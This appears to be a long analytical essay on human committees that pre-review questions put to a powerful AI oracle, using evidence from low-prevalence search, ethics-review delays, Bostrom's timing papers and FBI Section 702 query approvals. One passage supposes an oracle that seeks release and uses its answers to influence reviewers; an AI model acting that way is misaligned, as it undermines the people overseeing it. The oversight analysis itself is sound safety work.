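Dangerous questions may be very rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, report these figures and give the usual explanation, which is that people stop searching sooner and become less willing to say they have found something. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to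 mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

People are even more likely to miss items that appear less often. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If one question in 1,000 is dangerous, a committee that reviews 1,500 questions a year will see one or two dangerous ones.

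These experiments test quick visual searches, which are very different from an hour of discussion among experts. Discussion may well help, and some studies have found fewer misses when two people search the same image. But Kunar and colleagues note that simply making people respond more slowly did little good.

Urging reviewers to be more careful can make them raise more false alarms. Kunar and colleagues asked 60 people without medical training to look for cancers in 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained one. Some participants received false feedback that they were missing about 40% of cancers, twice the supposed average. They then missed fewer cancers than people who received no feedback, but they also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not measurably change. A committee under the same pressure might catch more of the dangerous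 questions mainly by refusing more questions of every kind.

Planting known targets works better. Airport security systems do this by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on students looking for a letter T among Ls. In the first experiment, a T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Mixing in 50 extra trials that all contained a T, with feedback after each, raised the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary trials, without adding false alarms.

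The benefit did not extend to kinds of target that the experimenters never planted. When students searched for both T and O but every planted target was a T, they became no better at finding O. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the planted targets drew students' gaze towards similar shapes, while the number of items they inspected stayed about the same. By analogy, a committee that sees only planted questions about viruses may get better at spotting those but not questions about power grids.

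Planted questions also measure how much the committee catches. Someone outside the committee would have to write questions that look real, mix them in with the others, and make sure that any the committee approves never reach the oracle. The number needed is larger than one might expect. If reviewers refuse every planted question, the number n that supports a claimed catch rate of at least c, with 95% confidence, is

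n = ln(20) / −ln(c)

The committee would have to catch 59 planted questions without a miss to claim a 95% catch rate, and 299 to claim 99%. If one in 20 of its 1,500 questions a year were planted, reaching 59 would take about nine months and reaching 299 about four years.

A single overall catch rate can also hide the kinds of error a reviewer often misses. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of planted errors when the wrong figure belonged to another company, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. An oracle committee would have to measure its catch rate separately for each kind of danger, using that many planted questions for each.

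### An innocent question with a dangerous answer

Even with unlimited time, a reviewer of questions can miss a danger that lies in the answer. Suppose a radio engineer wants to ask an oracle for the fastest way to find the point of a regular grid that lies closest to a given point, in any number of dimensions. Engineers face this problem when they separate signals arriving at many antennas, but some modern encryption is secure only if nobody can solve it quickly in hundreds of dimensions. It would be useful and harmless to learn that existing methods are close to the best possible, whereas a fast general method might let anyone who has it read other people's encrypted messages.

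A committee that sees only the question can still confirm that the engineer works on antennas and that the question fits the work. A cryptographer on the committee would probably notice the connection with encryption, though a panel of biologists might not. The committee could also ask the engineer to restrict the question to the few dimensions that the equipment uses. That would reduce the risk but not remove it, because a method for ten dimensions may also work for five hundred.

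But the committee cannot know which reply the oracle will give, since nobody yet knows whether a fast method exists. It therefore lacks the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. If one such question in 1,000 has a dangerous answer, the committee can be sure of stopping it only by banning all 1,000 questions, which also gives up 999 harmless answers.

Reading each answer before release would let the committee withhold only dangerous answers. But if each answer takes an hour to review, as each question does, the five-person committee can handle 15 questions a week instead of 30. If each answer is a new mathematical method that takes five hours to review, the committee can handle five questions a week. The members also have to work out what the answer makes possible, which may be beyond them if the oracle is much more capable than they are.

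Reading answers also exposes the committee to the oracle. If the oracle is trustworthy, the main drawback is that five more people learn a dangerous method. If it seeks release, as Armstrong and O'Rorke assume in their worst case, every answer is an opportunity to influence the people who decide what gets out. An engineer might read a dozen of its answers in a year, while the committee, at 15 a week, would read 750. A second panel with no power to change the rules could read the answers instead, but the project would then have to find and pay twice as many experts.

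As in the game with the strong and weak defenders, a refusal reveals information. An engineer who gets no reply to the grid question can infer that a fast method probably exists. The committee could weaken that inference by also withholding a random 1% of harmless answers. Only about 9% of withheld answers would then be dangerous, but that is still about 90 times the original rate of one in 1,000, and the committee would withhold about ten harmless answers for each dangerous one.

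### Reading an approval rate

A committee's approval rate doesn't show how well it catches dangerous questions. Suppose it reviews 1,500 questions in a year, approves 99% and refuses 15. Those 15 could be the only dangerous ones, or there could have been 150, of which the committee missed 135. It could also be that none were dangerous and every refusal was a mistake. The review may also do some good that the approval rate doesn't measure, if askers dropped or reworded their riskier questions because they expected a refusal.

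Lijo's experiment includes a case of thorough review with no refusals. When the AI reviewer was told nothing about the drafter's record, it checked every line of 20 briefs and corrected nothing, because nothing was wrong. Someone who saw only the outcomes could not tell these reviews from those in which the reviewer approved a brief without looking anything up.

The ambiguity is easy to see in symbols. The share of questions that a committee refuses is

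r = dc + (1 − d)f

Here d is the share of questions that are dangerous, c is the catch rate, and f is the share of harmless questions that the committee refuses by mistake. One published figure cannot determine three unknowns. But planted dangerous questions give an estimate of c, and planted harmless ones give an estimate of f, so the organisation can work out the third:

d = (r − f) / (c − f)

If a committee refuses 3% of its questions, catches 80% of planted dangerous ones and wrongly refuses 1% of planted harmless ones, then about 2.5% of its questions are dangerous. If it reviews 1,500 questions a year, about 38 are dangerous, and it approves about eight of those. When dangerous questions are rare, the estimate is sensitive to the rate of mistaken refusals. If that rate were 2%, the number of dangerous questions would fall by half, to 19. The estimate also assumes that the planted questions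 are about as hard to recognise as the real ones.

Random assignment offers another test, as it did for the patent examiners. If two panels draw questions at random from the same pool, and one approves 90% while the other approves 99%, differences between the people asking cannot explain much of the gap. To find out which panel is right, the organisation could give experts ample time to review a sample of past questions, then compare their verdicts with the panels' decisions under their usual workload. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for testing human oversight. It would be more informative than a log of review times, since a reviewer can leave a question open for an hour without thinking about it.

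## What is lost while a question waits

At 95% utilisation, questions wait an average of just over three working days for the five-person committee. That wait makes some answers worthless but doesn't reduce the value of others. Whether review is too slow therefore depends on the cost of delay, which is the value lost for each unit of time an answer is delayed.

### How answers lose value

Some answers lose value steadily. Suppose a hospital network asks an oracle which of two common heart drugs saves more patients. Every week without an answer, some patients get the worse drug, and a later answer cannot help them. The tenth week of waiting harms about as many patients as the first.

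Other answers lose nearly all their value at a deadline. If an evacuation takes a day, an answer to "Which districts will the river flood on Friday?" is as useful on Wednesday as on Monday, but useless on Saturday. For such questions, the chance of a long wait matters more than the average wait. If review times are exponentially distributed and reviewers are busy 95% of the time, about one question in five waits longer than a working week.

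In a third pattern, rivals are looking for the same answer. A battery maker that asks which electrolyte lasts longest wants to know before its competitors do. If there is a 5% chance each month that a competitor finds out, the chance that none has after a year is 54%. A company that is beaten to the answer loses its lead, but its customers may lose little if a competitor sells them the same battery.

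Some questions can wait without loss. A space agency might ask where to land a probe that it will not start designing for five years, and a delay would matter only if the answer came after the designers needed it.

Project managers use similar patterns to decide which work to do first. The curves in *Triage Tables* (2021), a guide to sorting a team's tasks, include losses that jump after a deadline and losses that come much later, if at all. An oracle committee could likewise review the flood question before the probe question. This would reduce the total loss without adding reviewers, but it would give every asker a reason to claim urgency. *Classes of Service in Kanban* (2024) tests such claims by treating a deadline as real only if something bad, such as a penalty, happens on that date.

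### When review is worth the wait

Reviewing a question before the oracle answers it pays if

d × c × H > D + R + F

As before, d is the chance that a question is dangerous and c is the catch rate. H is the harm a dangerous question causes if nobody stops it, D is the loss from delay over the whole wait, R is the cost of the reviewers' time, and F is the expected loss from wrongly refusing good questions.

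Suppose one question in 100,000 is dangerous, reviewers catch half of the dangerous ones, and each one they miss causes $1 billion of harm. Reviewing a question then prevents $5,000 of harm on average. If delaying a question costs $1,000 a day, a seven-day wait costs $7,000, so the review isn't worthwhile even if the reviewers are unpaid and never refuse a harmless question.

A two-day wait costs $2,000. Five experts who each spend an hour on the question, at $200 an hour, cost $1,000. If they wrongly refuse 1% of harmless questions, and a typical answer is worth $100,000, mistaken refusals cost another $1,000 per harmless question on average. The total is $4,000, which is below the $5,000 limit, so the review is worthwhile. It would break even if the wait were three days.

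If the harm were $1 trillion, reviewing a question would prevent $5 million of harm on average, enough to justify a wait of more than 13 years. But if only one question in 100 million were dangerous, the benefit would fall back to $5,000, and a seven-day wait would again be too long. The table shows the longest wait that review can justify, assuming the same 50% catch rate, $1,000 cost per day of delay, and $2,000 cost of reviewers and mistaken refusals.

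| Chance that a question is dangerous | Harm of $1 billion | Harm of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 498 days | about 1,370 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 days | about 14 years |
| 1 in 10 million | review never pays | 48 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | review never pays | review never pays |

A committee would need too long to learn from its own records which row is right. If it looks back over n questions and finds none dangerous, it can be 95% confident only that the true share of dangerous questions is below about 3/n. Showing that fewer than one question in 100,000 is dangerous would take 300,000 harmless questions, or 200 years at 1,500 a year. People who disagree about how common dangerous questions are will therefore disagree about the review.

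The same kind of comparison can give a clear result when better data exist. Bioethics Today's *The value of lives lost and extended* describes how two University of Chicago economists studied an American programme to speed up the review of new drugs. They estimated its benefit at $18 billion to $31 billion and its harm at 55,600 lost years of life, worth $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit exceeds the highest estimate of the harm. But for an oracle, reasonable people could choose values of d that differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

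The condition also assumes that people whose questions the committee refuses cannot get the answers elsewhere. If half of them can, review prevents only half as much harm. The condition counts everyone's gains and losses, whereas a developer loses revenue from delay and would bear only part of the harm. A developer might therefore drop a review that is worthwhile for society as a whole.

### When each question depends on the last answer

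As in the 40-question inquiry, waits add up when a researcher needs each answer before asking the next question, and the total delay can cost more than the review is worth. Suppose an inquiry takes 20 questions, its result is useless until all 20 answers are in, and finishing a day later costs $1,000. If the researcher submits all the questions together and the committee returns them after a week, the delay costs $7,000. Reviewers' time and mistaken refusals, at $2,000 per question, bring the total to $47,000. With the original figures of 1 in 100,000 and $1 billion, the review prevents $100,000 of harm, so it is easily worthwhile.

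If each question depends on the answer before it, 20 questions at a week each take 20 weeks. The delay now costs $140,000 and the total is $180,000, well above the benefit, even though the danger of the questions and the speed of the reviewers haven't changed. Cutting each wait to two days would reduce the total to $80,000 and make the review worthwhile again.

Delay does even more harm to a chain of questions when there is a deadline. If the researcher needs the result in ten weeks, weekly reviews allow only ten of the 20 questions, and the half-finished inquiry may be of no use.

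Mistaken refusals also add up along the chain. If reviewers wrongly refuse 1% of harmless questions, 18% of harmless 20-question inquiries will be refused at least once. If they refuse 5%, 64% will. A refusal at question 15 could waste the previous 14 weeks of work, so multiplying the refusal rate by the value of a single answer understates the loss.

### Estimates of lives lost to ethics review

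Medical research is one of the few fields where people have tried to measure what is lost by requiring prior approval. Studies on human subjects usually need approval from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, reports that applications in New South Wales spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012. The committees had them for 45 of those days, and the researchers had them for the other 32, presumably to make changes.

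Hunter examines an estimate that Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider published in 2011. It concerns ISIS-2, an international trial in the 1980s of drugs against blood clots in heart attack patients. American doctors had to obtain fully informed consent and British doctors did not, and the United States enrolled patients much more slowly. Whitney and Schneider calculated that the trial would have finished eight months earlier if the United States had enrolled as many patients as Britain. They then multiplied four numbers:

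19,633 patients a month × 5.6% fewer deaths × 8 months × 75% uptake ≈ 6,600 lives

Their published total is 6,538, and the small difference is probably due to rounding. On these figures, each month of delay led to about 820 deaths.

The estimate is a poor measure of the harm caused by waiting for a committee. As Hunter points out, the eight months came from the consent rules, and researchers ought to obtain consent whether or not a committee makes them. ISIS-2 also tested an unusually effective treatment for a common condition. Many trials find no benefit, and delaying those causes no deaths, so the loss from delaying an average trial must be far smaller.

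Hunter also argues that researchers do other work while they wait, so the total amount of research hardly falls. This is convincing when one study is about as useful as another, but not when a particular study is urgent. Among an oracle's users, an engineer with five projects loses little if one of them waits a week, but a team tracing the source of an outbreak may have nothing else worth doing.

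Good data on how review affects research overall are scarce. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, found that the United States had no national system for collecting such evidence. They judged review likely to be burdensome in only one case, research at several centres, where several local boards examine the same study.

Pearce (2026), in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, argues that ethics delays cause far more deaths than they prevent. But much of Pearce's evidence is about regulators deciding which drugs may be sold, not ethics committees deciding which studies may begin. Min-Fu Tsan replied that Pearce had no data showing that ethics review delays trials.

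Pearce answered with several studies in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* (2026). In one, the median time from a study's kickoff call to central ethics approval was 216 days, though that may include time researchers spent preparing their application. The Real-Time IRB project is better evidence of avoidable delay, because it cut turnaround from 63 days to 18.8.

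Pearce would let terminally ill patients decide for themselves whether to accept the risks of a trial. That argument does not apply to dangerous oracle questions, because most of the people at risk would not be the ones asking.

### Faster approval during the pandemic

Ethics committees can work much faster in an emergency. *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* (IJkema, Janssens and colleagues, 2021) compared 28 COVID-19 studies from 2020 with 443 regular studies from the same months of 2019. The median time to a decision was 10.5 days for the COVID-19 studies and 98 days for the others. Of that time, the committees themselves took eight days for the COVID-19 studies and 50 for the others.

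The Dutch committees met online at short notice, and some set up special subcommittees. Most accepted incomplete paperwork as long as the rest arrived before the final decision. They also gave COVID-19 studies priority at a time when much other research had stopped.

IJkema and colleagues found no evidence that the quality of review suffered, but they relied on what reviewers and researchers told them and did not count missed problems. Of the 21 committee representatives who had used the fast procedure, 19 said its quality equalled that of normal review, but only 13 said it was as strict, and four said it was less strict. If less strict review missed more problems, the fast procedure gained part of its speed by reducing safety.

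Five of the 21 Dutch representatives thought that giving COVID-19 studies priority had delayed other research. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* reports a similar pattern. During the pandemic, the median time for expedited reviews fell from 15.5 to 9.5 working days, while the median for regular reviews rose from 9.5 to 11. An oracle committee could set other questions aside during a flood or an epidemic, but it could not give every question that priority.

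RECOVERY, a British trial of COVID-19 treatments, shows how speed can save lives. It began enrolling patients nine days after its organisers submitted the plan, and in June 2020 they announced that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* (Knowlson and Torgerson, 2020) estimates that the finding saved about 260 hospital patients in the United Kingdom in the first month.

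They also estimate that another 2,880 patients would have survived if hospitals had enrolled half of the eligible patients instead of about 15%, because the result could then have come out on 9 April. This loss came from slow enrolment, not ethics review. The total includes patients who entered hospital after the June announcement, when doctors could already use the drug. Without them, the figure is about 2,600.

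The harm from delay can also change quickly. A day's delay led to about 39 more deaths on average between 9 April and mid-June, but would have led to only about nine more in the month after that, when fewer people were in hospital with the disease. A committee that estimated this harm when a question arrived might have to estimate it again a few weeks later.

Vaccine development was faster still. Pearce notes that vaccines arrived in about ten months instead of the usual ten to fifteen years, and gives much of the credit to governments that funded trials, manufacturing and purchasing in parallel. An oracle inquiry could save time this way only on questions that did not depend on earlier answers.

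### Delay and the risk of extinction

So far we have measured harm in dollars or lives. If a powerful AI could cause human extinction, the comparison depends heavily on how much the future is worth and to whom.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argues that an advanced civilisation could spread through our supercluster of galaxies and support an enormous number of good lives. By the paper's most conservative estimate, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians who want to maximise total wellbeing should still put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed, because a delay loses only a small part of the future and extinction loses all of it. Lowering that risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. For example, 1% of a future lasting a billion years is 10 million years.

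By the same calculation, delaying all progress for a week would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 52 billion. A committee would normally delay only a single inquiry, so an even smaller reduction would justify the wait. But nobody can measure such a small change in risk, or be sure of its direction. Review could raise the risk if it let a less careful rival get ahead or delayed a defence against a pandemic, and Bostrom's argument would then count against it.

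Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what launch date for superintelligence, roughly an AI far more capable than humans, would be best for people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would allow medicine to reverse ageing, raising average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching immediately would then give people a higher life expectancy than never launching, as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%.

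Waiting can still be the better choice if it makes the AI safer. According to a table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and over nine years when it starts at 50%. If safety work achieves nothing, an immediate launch is best even at a risk of 95%. Likewise, a committee that never caught a dangerous question could not justify any delay.

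Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can test it directly. In the models that include this effect, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. An oracle committee would work at that late stage, but Bostrom considers a single pause before launch rather than a wait before every question.

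We can use the basic model to compare delay with risk, as in the 2003 paper. When the risk is low, a year's delay shortens the average person's expected life by about 34 years. They have roughly a one-in-40 chance of dying that year and missing 1,400 years, which is an expected loss of 35 years, and we subtract the year they live through while waiting. Each percentage point of extinction risk shortens expected life by 14 years, so lowering the risk by one point justifies a delay of up to about five months.

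The next table shows which premises account for the gap between five months and 10 million years. Its last two rows assume that the future produces value at a constant rate after the delay.

| Whose lives count | Further assumption | Delay worth accepting to lower the risk by one point |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | A successful launch gives them 1,400 more years | 5 months |
| People now alive | A successful launch gives them 60 more years | 14 months |
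| Everyone who might ever live | The future lasts a billion years, and all lives count equally | 10 million years |
| Everyone who might ever live | Value counts for 3% less with each year it lies in the future | 4 months |

Accepting the longest delay requires two moral premises: that it matters whether future people come to exist, and that their lives count about as much however far in the future they are. If either premise is dropped, the acceptable delay shrinks to months. Bostrom allowed for some discounting of the future in 2003, and at 0.1% a year, a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk would still be worth about ten years of delay.

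The later paper does not retract the earlier one. In 2003, Bostrom had already written that utilitarians who care mainly about existing people would have to weigh the danger of dying of old age against that of a catastrophe. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom declined to endorse that narrower moral view all things considered, but defended working out its implications. One commenter objected that the model treats death as the worst outcome and ignores the possibility that a few powerful people could use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

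In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the model also leaves out much of what living people want. Many care about future generations, and Haggstrom doubts the average person would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000. Haggstrom would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone built superintelligence. By Bostrom's figures, about 62 million people would die during a year spent seeking that consent, though nobody knows how many of them an earlier launch would save.

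## Two systems in which officials approve each search or data request

An oracle committee would review single questions, whereas ethics committees review whole research projects. Its work would be closer to that of officials who approve individual searches of sensitive data. In the United States, FBI agents need a lawyer's approval before they search one large surveillance database for information about an American. In Britain, an independent office decides most police requests for records of people's phone calls and messages.

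The American database holds communications collected under Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It let intelligence agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ODNI (2026), estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025. The FBI receives messages for only about 3% of them, but if one of those targets writes to an American, the FBI gets that conversation. Agents can then search the messages the FBI holds for the American's name, phone number or email address.

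### How the FBI came to need a lawyer's approval

To meet the legal standard for a search, an agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search to avoid bringing up other material unnecessarily.

For years, agents applied this standard largely by themselves. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) reports that from about 2016, the department's National Security Division found more and more improper searches. Many came from a tool that ran a long list of names under a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations. One such batch covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In 2018, the special court that supervises this surveillance found that the FBI's practices violated the statute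 and the Constitution.

The FBI's first remedy was to require agents to give a written reason for searching for an American, but they could pick one from a menu. The court doubted that this achieved much, and in late 2021 the FBI began requiring reasons in the agent's own words. Some agents still found ways to read the results without giving a reason, because they didn't have to enter one until after the search had run. Since September 2023, agents have had to write the reason before running the search.

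Two other changes in 2021 probably did more. Until then, searches of the FBI's systems had included Section 702 data unless the agent opted out, and many agents searched it without realising. The FBI changed the default so that agents had to opt in. It also required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches, and later for batches of any size. Batches had produced tens of thousands of improper searches between 2019 and 2021. After the rule covered every batch, the National Security Division found only two batch searches that failed the legal standard.

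In April 2024, Congress went further with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American in advance. The FBI chose to let only lawyers approve these searches. The act also required the Justice Department to audit each search within 180 days.

### One search from request to audit

Suppose an agent in Chicago is investigating a foreign spy and finds an American's email address among the spy's contacts. The agent wants to know whether the spy is recruiting this person. The agent fills out an approval form with the facts that make a search likely to produce foreign intelligence, and sends it to the field office's lawyer. An approval lasts up to 180 days.

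The agent then opens the search system, opts in to Section 702 data and marks the address as an American's. The agent must enter the written reason, the lawyer's name and the date of approval before the system will run the search. The form is separate from the system, so nothing ensures that the agent types exactly what the lawyer approved.

If the address belonged to an elected official, a candidate or a journalist, the agent would also need approval from a senior lawyer at headquarters and from the FBI's Deputy Director. Several witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that such requests could wait for weeks or months. Paul Abbate, Deputy Director until January 2025, said he checked whether each search was lawful and whether the FBI could get the information less intrusively. He turned down several requests. The FBI keeps no record of requests that fail, so nobody can calculate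 a refusal rate or study what the refused requests had in common.

In an emergency, the agent can skip the approval if there is reason to believe the search could help prevent death or serious injury. The agent must still write down the facts that justify the search.

Each week, the National Security Division obtains logs of the searches and begins its audit. If the reason for a search is unclear, its lawyers contact the agent or the agent's field office. They report violations to the court and to Congress. The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing has also checked every search for an American since the 2024 law.

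### What the auditors found

In the first year under the new law, the National Security Division audited about 9,089 searches that agents had marked as concerning Americans. It found 127 violations, a compliance rate of 98.6%. In 68 of these violations, the search failed the legal standard, and most of the others broke procedural rules.

| What went wrong | Searches |
|---|---|
| Typing error in the search term | 37 |
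| Search broader than the one approved | 13 |
| Too few facts to justify the search | 18 |
| No prior approval from a lawyer | 49 |
| Inadequate written reason in an emergency | 3 |

The seven violations missing from the table are probably seven searches about journalists. The agent correctly wrote on the form that the searches needed the Deputy Director's approval. The lawyer who reviewed the form approved them without pointing out that this approval was missing, and the agent ran them before auditors caught the mistake.

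In most of the 68 searches that failed the legal standard, the lawyer had approved a proper search, but the agent then misspelled a name or left out a limit, such as a restriction to one type of case. An oracle project could prevent such errors by having software send the approved question to the AI, so that nobody retypes it.

That leaves at most 18 searches, or one in 500, that agents ran without enough facts to justify them. But, like a committee's approval rate, this figure does not measure how many bad requests the lawyers caught. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not recheck individual searches either, and relied on the National Security Division's legal judgments.

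Compliance had already improved substantially before lawyers reviewed every search. The FBI's internal auditors found that 82% of a sample of 2,159 searches from April 2020 to March 2021 met the legal standard, compared with 96% of a sample of 558 searches from July 2021 to March 2022. Between the two periods, the FBI changed the default setting and began requiring approval for large batches, but it did not yet require approval for ordinary searches.

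The samples also included searches of data from other kinds of surveillance, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable with the 99.3% of searches that met the standard after the 2024 law. But the National Security Division's own reviews show a similar pattern, with the share of searches failing the standard falling from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to less than 1% after the law. Universal approval probably contributed to the last drop, but most of the improvement followed less burdensome measures.

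### Searches that escaped approval

The agent decides whether a search concerns an American. If the agent marks the search as concerning a foreigner, no lawyer has to approve it, and the audit that covers every search for an American does not include it.

To look for such mistakes, the National Security Division reviewed 11,165 searches marked as foreign, mostly from 18 field offices. It found 66 that concerned Americans, about 0.6%. In seven of these, the agent had obtained approval anyway, so 59 were run without it. One agent working from outdated guidance was responsible for 37 of the mislabelled searches.

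That is a great improvement on 2021, when the division found more than 60,000 labelling errors, over 90% of which removed protection. But even a low rate can matter if agents run many searches marked as foreign. If they ran 100,000 a year and 59 in every 11,165 bypassed approval, the total would be about 530 a year, four times the number of violations in the audit of searches marked as American.

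The FBI also discovered that it had not been counting some searches. A filter in its main system let agents pick someone from a list of people in contact with a target and read that person's messages. The system treated this as sorting results the agent already had. In August 2024, the National Security Division learned of the filter and began to suspect that each use was a new search. The division's lawyers had no access to the system and knew it mainly from watching agents use it.

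They eventually concluded that using the filter counted as a search. Some uses had probably targeted Americans without the required approval or written reason. The division thought most would have met the legal standard, because the filter only narrowed an earlier search, but it could not check because the system had not recorded them. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored it later that year, after changing the system to record each use and prompt users with the usual questions.

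The privacy advocate Elizabeth Goitein (2026) argued in testimony to Congress that the real number of searches may be much higher than the official one because some searches are not tracked. The 98.6% compliance rate has the same weakness, since it covers only searches that the system recorded and the agent marked correctly.

An oracle committee would face a similar dispute over what counts as a question. A user might ask the AI to shorten an answer, compare two parts of it or expand on a single step. Even if the committee had approved the original answer, a request to "expand on step four" could bring out the dangerous detail that the answer left out. Before anyone uses the system, the committee would need to decide which follow-ups require approval, and the system would have to record every follow-up.

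### Searches that agents no longer run

The number of FBI searches for Americans' data has fallen enormously. The table gives the official estimates for each twelve months ending in November.

| Year | Searches for Americans' data |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

These figures leave out repeated searches for the same term, which is one reason the auditors counted more searches for 2024 than the table shows. The peak in 2021 came mainly from large batches in one investigation of foreign hackers.

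The number of searches fell by 96% after the changes of 2021 and by another 52% in 2023, before Congress required approval for every search. It fell by a further 90% in 2024, when the new law was in force for a little over half the year. The law may well have contributed to that drop, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not analyse the causes, and neither had the FBI or the National Security Division.

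In 2025, the number rose by about a third. The FBI reported the increase in a letter to Congress but did not explain it, according to The Record, and the bureau declined to comment. Agents may have grown used to the procedure, or they may have had more cases that called for a search.

Fewer searches are good for privacy if the missing ones were improper. The surveillance court took the decline before the 2024 law as a sign that the FBI was intruding less on Americans. But most of the searches that disappeared after 2023 were probably lawful under the rules of the time. If 3.1% of the searches in 2023 failed the legal standard, as in 2022, about 1,800 were improper, whereas the total fell by more than 51,000 the following year. The new law did ban some of the missing searches, such as most of those made only to find evidence of ordinary crime.

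A lawful search may not be useful, and many find nothing, but ODNI points out that an empty result can also be valuable. If an American shares a name and travel pattern with a terrorist, a search may show that they are different people and spare the American further investigation. An agent who skips the search never learns what it would have shown, so the records don't show the loss.

Several FBI and National Security Division officials were very worried that agents were missing threats. They attributed the decline to paperwork, "audit fatigue" from answering auditors' questions, and fear of discipline. Some had heard colleagues say the "juice is not worth the squeeze". Others had heard what happens to agents who make a mistake called "FISA jail", after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

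The evidence for deterrence is mostly second-hand. None of the interviewees who ran searches admitted to being reluctant, and some users said they did not find the audits a great burden. People may hesitate to tell an inspector that they avoid a lawful part of their job. It may also be that a few stories spread widely and made the fear seem more common than it was.

The fear was out of proportion to the penalties. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI considered more than 800 cases of possible misconduct or carelessness in searches and found negligence in six. All six agents lost access until they completed more training. The FBI referred only one other employee for investigation of suspected intentional or reckless misconduct.

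The process could still be unpleasant for the agents involved, even when it cleared them, and some waited months for a decision. A government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, states that anyone involved in a violation immediately loses access to the raw data while the FBI reviews the case. However, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that suspension was not automatic and that officials sometimes waived it for errors such as misspellings. An agent who had read only the fact sheet could reasonably conclude that a typing mistake would interrupt an investigation.

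Approval can also reassure the people who have to ask for it. One field office went further than the law required and had a lawyer approve every Section 702 search, including searches about foreigners. Its lawyers did not find the work excessive, and agents appreciated the "top cover" of having someone else's approval on file. This was only one office, but its experience suggests that asking permission deters people less than the prospect of being blamed afterwards.

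Almost every witness wanted a practice system in which agents could learn to write proper searches without risking a violation. The FBI's auditors had built a training tool that rated a proposed search as low, medium or high risk and gave the reasons. Some witnesses feared that the tool would make matters worse, because an agent might drop a good search rated high risk instead of adding the missing facts.

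For an oracle, deterred questions would count as a drawback of review, along with delay, to be weighed against the harm that review prevents. The committee's records would show how long submitted questions waited and how many it refused, but not the questions that someone, such as a doctor, decided were too much trouble to submit. An anonymous survey of users could give some idea of how many questions were deterred, though it would miss people who had never considered asking.

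### Auditing everything with six people

During the inspector's review, the FBI unit that audited these searches had three permanent employees and three contractors, and more than a dozen posts were vacant. A government hiring freeze in January 2025 stopped it from filling them, and the contract that supplied the three contractors was due to end in 2026. In March 2025, the FBI told staff that the Office of Internal Auditing would lose its independent status and its own assistant director.

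If six people split 9,089 searches evenly, each would check about 1,500 a year, on top of the unit's other audits. At the 2023 level, each would check about 9,500, and at the 2021 peak, nearly half a million. The FBI can check every search because agents now run so few, and the burden of the checks may be part of the reason for the decline.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended that the National Security Division keep reviewing every search for an American, while the FBI's auditors focus on what the division does not cover. The division is independent of the FBI and has more legal expertise. Removing the overlap would also give agents fewer questions to answer.

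### What Congress did in 2026

The 2024 law renewed Section 702 for only two years. In April 2026, Congress could not agree on a longer renewal and passed a short extension. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, reported that some members of both parties were holding out for a rule requiring the FBI to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages. On 11 June, the House failed to pass another short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Section 702 expired the next day.

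Surveillance did not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that court authorisations in force remain valid until they expire, and that the old rules still apply to them. The court had reportedly approved a new one-year authorisation in March. Agents should therefore still need a lawyer's approval for their searches. However, the separate duty to audit every search was due to end by 20 April 2026 under the 2024 law.

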